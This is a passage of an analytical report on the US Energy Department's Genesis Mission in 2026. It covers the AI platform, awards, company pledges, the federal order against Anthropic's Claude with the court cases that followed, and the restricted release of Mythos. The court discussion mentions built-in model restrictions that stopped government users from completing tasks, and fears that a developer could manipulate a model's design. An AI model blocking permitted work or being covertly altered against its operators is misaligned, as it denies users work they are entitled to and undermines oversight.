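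Gil argued for urgency because AI could speed up some work by 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times, so an adversary that adopted it first might become "1,000x better". That conclusion does not follow, because a calculation that runs 1,000 times faster may save little time overall if researchers still spend months growing a crystal or waiting for an instrument. DOE's own goal, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, was far more modest. Gil proposed to judge the mission by its computing capacity, the quality of its data, the ability of its models and the number of scientists using them, none of which measures whether research has become more productive.

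Gil was more convincing on data security. Critics worried that the mission would give companies unprecedented access to federal scientific data, a concern raised in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Trump's AI 'Genesis Mission'*. Gil replied that the mission would use many specialised models and restrict each one according to its training data. DOE might share a model trained only on public data, but companies could not take away one that incorporated classified information. "We know that models represent data," he said, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site.

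Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a select group of companies. He agreed, and DOE kept its requests for information open into January. He gave a weaker answer when Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia complained that data centres had raised his constituents' electricity bills. Gil described plans for nuclear energy and for fusion power plants in the early 2030s, which would not lower bills in the near term.

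Some researchers outside the United States wanted a shared international programme. Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask* noted that the order barely mentions cooperation with other countries and only requires Kratsios to identify opportunities for it "to the extent appropriate".

The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, raised a more basic objection in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission* (2025), complaining that Wright had avoided the committee all year and that no agency head had appeared before it since the new Congress began. The order does little to keep Congress informed, because DOE's annual report, which must cover the platform's capabilities and its partnerships with companies, goes to the President through his science adviser and budget director. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had a legal duty to keep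 a committee of Congress fully and currently informed.

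## The Genesis platform and its company backers, 2026

The order that began the Genesis Mission gave DOE nine months to try to demonstrate a working platform. It provided no new money and no right to any company's model. On 22 July 2026, DOE played a video of the platform at a summit in Washington and announced the first 278 research projects that would use it. Companies supplied most of the platform's models. By October, 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, about eight times the sum DOE had originally offered to research teams.

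### How a researcher reaches a model

The platform's shared layer is the American Science Cloud, which links AI models, scientific data and computers at different DOE laboratories. Its Model Access Gateway sends a researcher's question to a language model and returns the answer. Researchers can use a chat page or connect the gateway to a programming assistant on their own computers. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* sets out the steps they must complete first:

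1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, wins a Genesis award, fills in a questionnaire about the resources the team needs and waits for approval to use the gateway.
2. Everyone on the team applies for an account. Staff at Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC, all science laboratories, can use their laboratory's own login. Staff at the three weapons laboratories use a DOE-wide identity service and may have to connect through their laboratory's network.
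3. The principal investigator registers the project and admits its members.
4. Each member creates a personal key and chooses a model.

Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said the single login had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video at the summit made the process sound quicker than it is: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Another line in the video was "no waiting on procurement", which is a gain because a university team no longer has to negotiate a contract with each developer.

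The Department of Energy's *OPENCODE CLI* (2026), a July setup card for a programming assistant, lists the models a user could configure, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Claude is listed despite the president's February order to stop using it, which a court had suspended. The card lists no Google model, although Google had promised all 17 laboratories accelerated access to some of its scientific tools.

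Companies already sold these models to the public, and some were no longer the newest. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex in February. The *API documentation* for USAi, a general AI service open to government users, lists later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. That list is more recent than DOE's July card, so the gateway may have added newer models since. DOE advises users to check the current list because the choice of models varies by project.

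Use of the chat page counts against an allocation that DOE gives to the project, according to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*. Researchers do not pay for each question. The user guides do not cover how DOE and the companies split the cost of that allocation.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of these models, so the gateway almost certainly sends questions to computers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. For Lawrence Berkeley's own portal, CBorg, the lab's *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* makes users subject to the cloud provider's terms and, in some cases, the developer's. DOE can decide who uses the gateway and how much, but a company can change or withdraw its model. In that respect, DOE has less control over the gateway's models than Los Alamos has over its copy of o3.

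### What the July demonstration proved

The video played at the summit just before lunch, after several delays. FedScoop found that some people were slightly disappointed that it was a recording, while others were glad to see anything of the project. Jens Dilling directs the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a laboratory whose staff built parts of the platform. He told FedScoop it was the first time he had seen it, and called it very impressive.

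A recording can show that the parts worked together at least once, but not how often they fail, how many people can use them at the same time, or whether a new user could repeat the task. The video described a complex scientific workflow, but FedScoop's account doesn't include a scientific result from it or identify the national challenge it addressed.

DOE showed the video 30 days before the order's deadline of 21 August. Since the order required only an attempt, the department could reasonably claim to have complied. In February, FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* had reported that DOE was preparing a minimum viable product, the simplest usable version. The format of the demonstration was undecided at that point.

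The setup cards are better evidence that the gateway worked than the video is, because the Department of Energy (DOE) would have had little reason to issue them for a system that did not exist. They give the gateway's internet address and commands for testing it, including one that asks a model to reply "OK". DOE's *Claude Code Setup Reference Card* (2026) gives similar instructions for Anthropic's programming assistant.

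In late October, the gateway was still open only to approved teams with Phase I awards, the smaller kind, and not to Phase II teams or laboratory staff without a Genesis project. American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists automated workflows, data discovery and model evaluations among the gateway's services, but the gateway's own page describes all three as planned and not yet active. Researchers could still build AI agents with separate software and connect them to the gateway. DOE's guidance recommends an agent only if a simpler tool will not do, and suggests starting with a read-only task so that the agent cannot change files.

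The Department of Energy's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* describes a platform that should eventually operate in open, restricted and classified environments, at both science and weapons laboratories. DOE was still introducing NNSA teams to the gateway when it wrote its guidance. For secret work, the frontier model known to be available to the weapons laboratories was still the isolated copy of o3 on Venado.

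### Who won the awards

DOE invited applications on 17 March 2026 for $293.76 million in funding across 21 areas, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reported more than 5,000 applications. In July, DOE chose 278 projects, fewer than 6 per cent of the applications. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) breaks down the selected projects by type of institution.

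| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Universities led most of the projects, but more companies than universities took part. DOE encouraged small teams to include an industry partner and required large teams to have one (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects between them, on subjects that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). These subjects are outside weapons design, but what staff learn from them may benefit the laboratories' other work.

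The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. FedScoop put the July total at $250 million. If that included the nuclear project, the others averaged about $690,000 each. All the winners were to receive access to the platform's models and agent software and to supercomputers at the laboratories. DOE still had to negotiate each of the July awards and could withdraw any of them.

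On 8 October DOE added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of SPARC, its demonstration fusion device. Lawrence Berkeley will lead work on AI that can run and design particle accelerators, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models.

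The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects, but the two announcements together list 296. The funding figures are harder to reconcile, because the July and October awards total about $409 million, well above the $293.76 million on offer. DOE may have found more money, or the figures may cover different years of funding.

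None of these announcements includes a measured scientific result from the platform. In October Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but gave no figure. A year into the mission, he told FedScoop that staff had prepared hundreds of datasets for use by AI and had set standards for doing so across the laboratories. This preparation is useful, but it does not show progress towards DOE's goal of doubling the productivity of American research. Most of the projects were only a few months old, so it was too early to fault them for lacking results.

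### What the companies pledged

In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organise its outside partnerships. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. That month the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding.

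The White House announced the larger pledge of $2.4 billion on 8 October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The two chip companies accounted for more than 60 per cent of the total. Some of the October money was probably not new. In November, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put industry's combined commitments at $2.5 billion, which is less than the sum of the July and October figures.

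Credits are also worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash, because the laboratory can spend them only on the issuing company's services and not on a technician, a microscope or a rival's model. The company sets the price of those services, and supplying them may cost it much less than the credits' announced value.

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published on the day of the summit, describes such an offer most clearly. OpenAI promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million in access to Codex, its programming tool, or roughly $2,000 each. It also promised $3 million in model use for two research campaigns and up to $10 million in model use for researchers who paid $2.5 million. The gifts and the discount came to about $14.5 million, while OpenAI's October pledge was nearly 14 times as large.

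OpenAI also offered "trusted national-laboratory leaders early access to selected models and features" so they could prepare tests and equipment. None of the company announcements of December 2025 had promised this. The offer did not extend to laboratory staff in general, and OpenAI decides which leaders are trusted, which models to share and how early to share them.

### Donated access and the laboratories' independence

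A laboratory that accepts credits from a company can still criticise it, but this may become harder once researchers have built their work around the company's model. Researchers using OpenAI's discount pay a quarter of the normal price, so their costs would rise fourfold if the offer ended. A laboratory director negotiating a renewal might therefore hesitate to publish an unfavourable safety test.

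One of OpenAI's two research campaigns has a more direct conflict of interest. It would examine where AI can already support meaningful scientific advances and where researchers still need evidence from the physical world. OpenAI would provide its models free for the study, whose findings could affect demand for its products. Even if the scientists do the work honestly, the arrangement is less independent than the biology experiment at Los Alamos, which the laboratory paid for from its own research funds.

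Some companies have more than one role in the mission. IBM promised up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, and DOE also selected it to lead a project (GovCon Wire). There is no evidence that the gift influenced the choice, and IBM has obvious expertise in the subject. Still, a department that depends on donations needs to show that donors have no advantage in its competitions.

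The gateway reduces dependence on any single company. Several models share a common interface, so a team using a programming assistant can switch from GPT-5.3 Codex to Claude by choosing another name on a menu, though it may still have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its checks. DOE also advises teams to keep their instructions for AI tools in a format that works with more than one company's product. These measures would help if one supplier withdrew or raised its prices, but much less if several companies ended their discounts together.

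DOE defends the partnerships mainly by citing its lack of money. Gil told FedScoop in November that partnerships were important because a shortage of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. In February he had argued that the mission should use the whole country's capital and engineering skill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). That article reported that the speed he wanted would require access to the large AI computers at Silicon Valley's biggest companies.

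Tourassi made a similar case for sharing the cost of hardware. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, she called Lux, the Oak Ridge computer that AMD helped pay for, "a true co-investment model". Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, argued that the platform "levels the playing field" between institutions. A small university team could use the same models as a large laboratory, even if the team could not otherwise afford them.

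This case is persuasive for ordinary research. A chemist who uses donated credits to screen possible battery materials can check the results in her laboratory, and she loses little if the next model comes from another company. The case is weaker for a laboratory that is supposed to test a developer's models or act as a check on the developer, because the donor may not like what it finds. DOE could limit the problem by paying for its safety tests itself and keeping the staff who run them out of negotiations over credits.

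### Models the laboratories can run themselves

In May 2026 Argonne, a science laboratory, launched an alternative, a service that runs openly available models on its own computers. These include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). The three companies have published the models' weights, so they can't switch off Argonne's copies. The service also runs AuroraGPT, which Argonne developed, and models for particular sciences.

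Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) traces the service's design to a 2025 paper on running several models at once "without relying on commercial cloud services". Researchers at eight other laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, can use the service. Applications include predicting disruptions in fusion plasma and filtering data from particle colliders. Argonne runs the service on two systems, Sophia and Metis, and plans to extend it to newer machines with Nvidia chips.

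The service still needs companies to build the chips and publish the models. Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, so Argonne's users work with less capable ones in return for control. That may suit a scientist who needs to classify a million images the same way every time, but not someone trying to find out how dangerous the newest model is.

Other laboratories combine the two approaches. Berkeley Lab's *CBorg* offers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through commercial clouds. It also offers free use of open models, including versions of Llama and two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, on the laboratory's own machines. Genesis teams can also run a model themselves on a supercomputer, using software called ExaServe. DOE's guidance advises this only for teams that have approved weights, computing time, people who know how to run a model, and a security plan.

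In August DOE announced a more ambitious project, Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with Arcee, an American AI company. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) says outsiders can help in three ways. They can contribute existing open models, supply scientific data and tests, or adapt Genesis-Science-1 to jobs such as assisting in a laboratory or replacing a slow simulation. The first deadline, for contributions to the model's initial training, was 14 August, only a week after the announcement. DOE planned to invite more contributions roughly every three months.

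The laboratories could keep using and retraining Genesis-Science-1 even if Arcee closed or changed its terms. Bennet gives no budget, size or release date for the model, so it is unclear how capable it will be compared with the strongest commercial models. Open release also limits its training data, since DOE could not train a public model on nuclear secrets.

### Other agencies and the Pentagon join

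The Genesis Mission began as a DOE programme, but at the July summit the White House presented it as a government-wide effort. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported contributions from more than 15 agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 20 agencies in all, including NASA and the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Transportation and the Interior. Japan became the first foreign participant in June through a $1 billion partnership with DOE.

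The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, committed more than $400 million to 20 test beds for Genesis experiments and $100 million to preparing data for AI. The Pentagon planned to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. If both Pentagon sums count towards the $5 billion, they make up nearly a third of it. Emil Michael, who runs Pentagon research and engineering, said his department was particularly interested in quantum technology and digital twins, which are simulations of real equipment or systems.

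The list of national challenges grew from 26 in February to 33. One addition is the use of AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. This makes the military side of an "AI for science" mission more explicit, but it does not show that the Pentagon changed the programme's direction, because NNSA's laboratories already do such work.

The order put civilian officials in charge of the mission, and nothing announced in July changed that. The Pentagon can still gain influence over the work by funding it. Its planned spending for 2027 exceeds the $1.2 billion the White House requested for DOE's own AI and quantum office that year, which both chambers of Congress rejected. DOE could keep formal control, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at Site Baker, while the Pentagon paid for a growing share of the research on the platform.

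### The dispute over research money

Genesis expanded while the administration was cutting funding for other science. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the federal programme funding a grant he was trying to renew would end. He then won Genesis money to use AI in designing synthetic genomes (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). His laboratory was already developing suitable AI methods, and a biologist whose work did not use AI would have had less chance of replacing a lost grant this way.

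The White House also asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. In Liu (2026), *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed DOE's $293 million but objected to this cut. He noted that NSF had for decades funded research that helped produce today's AI, and argued that future advances may also come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

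By November, Gil's office faced reports that it was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview with the American Institute of Physics (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Isaacs lost one federal grant and won another, but that does not show that DOE moved money between them. The $5 billion is also inconclusive, because agencies may have counted research they would have funded anyway, much as DOE's first Genesis awards in December 2025 included competitions that had opened in 2024.

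The dispute depends partly on what counts as diversion. DOE could leave every existing grant unchanged and still move money towards Genesis by offering new grants mainly for AI projects. If the total research budget stayed flat, other subjects would receive less. E&E News described the July funding as one of the clearest signs that the administration was steering research dollars towards AI.

New money from Congress would ease that conflict, but lawmakers had not passed a 2027 budget by late November. A temporary law kept DOE and the laboratories at 2026 spending levels until 11 December. A Senate draft proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, less than a fifth of what companies had pledged. Gil told FedScoop that the mission would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

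## The order to stop using Claude, February to October 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's dispute was with the Pentagon, not with DOE, which had signed a Genesis Mission agreement with the company ten weeks earlier. Scientists at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley were using Claude, and NNSA had worked with Anthropic on nuclear risk since 2024. The order therefore tested whether a civilian host can keep a model when the Defense Department is in a dispute with its developer.

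### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. They allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its August ruling.

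Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected mainly to a company deciding what the military may do. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Military Times. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that federal law already restricted both uses, according to R&D World. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications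 for NNSA* that the two sides clashed over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. The military would not have time to wait for a company's permission in such an attack.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

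Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon's compromise wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). OpenAI then announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. OpenAI later had to amend the deal, and Altman admitted he had rushed it. Anthropic may also have been close to an agreement. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

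### The order and NNSA's response

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He told all agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth then went further, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

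Trump did not specify whether the phase-out applied to NNSA, which oversees nuclear weapons but belongs to a civilian department. Without waiting for clarification, NNSA told its teams on Monday 2 March, the next working day, to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. Three days later the chief information officer of the Pentagon, which had started the dispute, gave the military 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

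The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, rejected a request to authorise Claude. At the Department of Health and Human Services, thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and programming projects, and some lost their work. The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that nearly three weeks after the post, various agencies still had no other formal guidance.

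### What happened at the laboratories

DOE's public statements left out much of what NNSA had done. On 6 March, four days after the stop-work orders, Salem quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". DOE gave The Hill the same answer on 17 March and did not respond when FedScoop asked about plans to phase out Claude. The instruction to pause work became public through records in Anthropic's lawsuit.

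Livermore, a weapons laboratory, probably had the most to lose, because its entire staff could use Claude. NNSA funds much of Livermore's research, so the pause should have stopped many of the projects that relied on the model. Neither NNSA nor Livermore appears to have announced whether the laboratory blocked the service for everyone or only for some projects, or when staff could use it again. Livermore used a service that Anthropic ran, so its scientists could have lost their saved work in a sudden shutdown, as happened at Health and Human Services.

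Lawrence Berkeley is a science laboratory, so NNSA's instruction did not apply there, but the President's order did. On 3 March the laboratory directed staff to its latest rules on using Claude "in light of recent federal direction" (Van Every (2026), in *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*). By July the terms for CBorg, Berkeley Lab's AI portal, covered Claude models supplied through Google's and Amazon's clouds. Staff could therefore use Claude by then, but the terms do not show whether the laboratory had cut it off in the spring. CBorg is not cleared for sensitive government information, even if unclassified, so this access was for open research.

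Idaho National Laboratory does not appear to have disclosed how it responded to the order. It took part in the 2025 trial day at which scientists tested Claude, but that does not mean it depended on the model a year later.

In early March, federally funded laboratories in general did not know whether they could keep using Claude without endangering their government work. R&D World reported that managers responded by freezing new uses, separating accounts and data by contract, and trying other companies' models. These measures took staff time even where Claude remained available.

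### The interruption to nuclear-risk testing

Testing a model requires running it, so NNSA's instruction, read literally, covered safety tests as well as everyday research. Anthropic could still run the nuclear classifier on its users' conversations, but under the stop-work orders it could not count on NNSA to check the results or suggest new warning signs. Neither side appears to have announced whether the joint work resumed.

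The pause did not reduce any danger from Claude, because the public could still use the model. Anthropic reported more than a million new users a day that week. If Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, that person still had access, but the officials best qualified to discover the problem had to stop looking for it.

The administration could have avoided this by exempting safety tests from the order. The order would still have denied Anthropic government business, and NNSA could have kept testing a product that millions of people used. Without such an exemption, a dispute about buying a model can also stop the government from learning how dangerous the model is.

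### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case challenged the President's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, and a supply-chain-risk designation under a law on sensitive military systems. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) named DOE, which had hosted Claude, among the defendants.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It stopped every defendant agency from enforcing the President's order and suspended the designation, according to PPC Land (2026). Lin delayed the injunction for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April. If NNSA lifted its pause that day, its work with Claude had stopped for about a month.

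The injunction did not force anyone to use Claude. Under its text, posted on the Department of Energy's website, agencies could still do anything they could lawfully have done on 27 February, before the order. DOE could have moved its scientists to another company's model for ordinary commercial or technical reasons. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, chose to put Anthropic back on its AI platform and its list of approved suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

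The government appealed on 2 April, then asked the appeals court to wait for the outcome of the other case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In her final decision on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had penalised it without a fair chance to respond. The law behind the designation concerns the risk of an adversary sabotaging a sensitive system. Lin found that this law did not let Hegseth exclude Anthropic from other agencies' work or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

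The Washington case concerned a second designation, which Hegseth made at about the same time under a different law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Parloff). On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld this designation 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. It noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once prevented government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

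The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the Washington majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

The two rulings were closer on the technical risk than their results suggest. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design". That fear makes more sense for a future version, which Anthropic would train before delivery, than for an installed one. The Pentagon reduces the risk by testing each version before approving it, but the tests might not reveal every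 unwanted restriction.

### What the rulings mean for laboratories with Pentagon work

The two decisions together left laboratories in the following position at the end of September, subject to further appeals.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The President's order, Hegseth's business ban and one designation | A second designation, under a different law |
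| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September |
| Effect on work that DOE funds | DOE may use Claude but does not have to | None |
| Effect on work that the Pentagon funds | Does not require the Pentagon to accept Claude | The Pentagon may prohibit Claude |

This is close to Amodei's position on 5 March, when he argued that a designation applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A laboratory's main contract is with DOE, but the Pentagon could presumably impose the restriction on any laboratory project it funds. A Sandia engineer might therefore be able to use Claude for fusion research but not for a military sensor.

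Hegseth's original ban was much broader. Read literally, it would have stopped any laboratory with a Pentagon contract from buying Claude for any purpose. It could also have affected the companies that run the laboratories, such as Honeywell, which owns Sandia's contractor and sells equipment to the military. Lin's ruling removed that threat to the companies' other work.

The narrower restriction can still affect civilian research. The Pentagon is a large customer at Sandia and Livermore, so managers there would have to keep Claude out of many projects. Engineers who work for both departments might also reuse code Claude wrote in Pentagon projects. Some laboratories may find it simpler to choose another model for everyone. The Pentagon could then influence which model civilian scientists use, despite having no authority over them. Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, which do little work for the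 Pentagon, would face much less pressure.

The same problem could arise on the Genesis platform, which by July included Claude among the models researchers could choose. The Pentagon is helping to pay for the mission and could require the projects it funds to use other models.

### Anthropic's return to DOE's programme

In October Anthropic joined the companies pledging support for the Genesis Mission, 13 days after the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's designation. DOE was working with the company again, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems.

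The events of February are strong evidence that the laboratories had no independence from the President. NNSA stopped using Claude within one working day because of a dispute it was not part of. The Secretary of Energy could have ordered it to continue, but the President can dismiss the Secretary at any time. A court lifted the ban after Anthropic brought a lawsuit in which DOE was a defendant.

The injunction allowed but did not require DOE to resume using Claude. Although other companies were ready to supply models, DOE offered Claude to Genesis researchers and accepted Anthropic's support. A scientist who depended on Claude was therefore better off at a DOE laboratory than on a Pentagon project, where Hegseth could still exclude the model after the September ruling. Hosting Claude at civilian laboratories did not protect access from the President, but it made access less dependent on the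 Pentagon once the courts had intervened.

DOE's decision may reflect a change of attitude in the White House as much as civilian judgement. On 17 April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos at about the same time. Even the Pentagon's position was not uniform, so Anthropic's return to DOE does not show that civilian officials would have resisted a President who still wanted the company excluded.

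Civilian agencies may also adopt contract terms like the Pentagon's. During the dispute, the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would let the government use an AI system "as necessary for any lawful Government purpose". If agencies adopted it widely, developers would face much the same demand from civilian buyers as from the Pentagon. A laboratory could then lose access to a model because the developer rejected the terms of the laboratory's own contract, even if the developer had no dispute with the Pentagon.

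## Who received the most restricted models in 2026

In April 2026, while its lawsuits against the government were under way, Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws, to selected organisations. It had withheld the model from the public. Most of the first recipients were private companies, but press reports also named three public bodies as early users: NSA, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. DOE had reasons to want the model too, but it is not established whether any national laboratory received it.

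### The companies and agencies Anthropic chose

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. They used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own code before hackers had a similar tool. Mozilla, for example, patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model. Partners paid for the amount of text the model read and wrote, which suggests that they used it as a service and did not receive the weights.

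About 40 organisations had access at first, but Anthropic named only 12, as Katz reported in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (2026). The programme later grew to roughly 150 or 200 organisations, depending on the report. The unnamed organisations could have included a national laboratory.

Anthropic did not fully control who used Mythos. Unauthorised users reached it through a third-party contractor, according to *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database. Axios' *"They screwed us"* reports that the White House also complained that Anthropic had given access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access.

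Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on what Mythos could do but did not include it in the April release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The omission was surprising because CISA helps defend civilian government networks, the kind of work Project Glasswing was for. The administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

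### The budget office's e-mail and the agencies' complaints

On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent cabinet departments an e-mail titled "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that officials were arranging safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI* presented this as preparation to supply the model, but noted that the e-mail did not promise access or give a date. Three days later an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office had no policy process under way on the matter (*OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026).

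On the day Anthropic disclosed that Mythos existed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell told Wall Street leaders to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems. The Treasury Department was still seeking access to it in mid-April.

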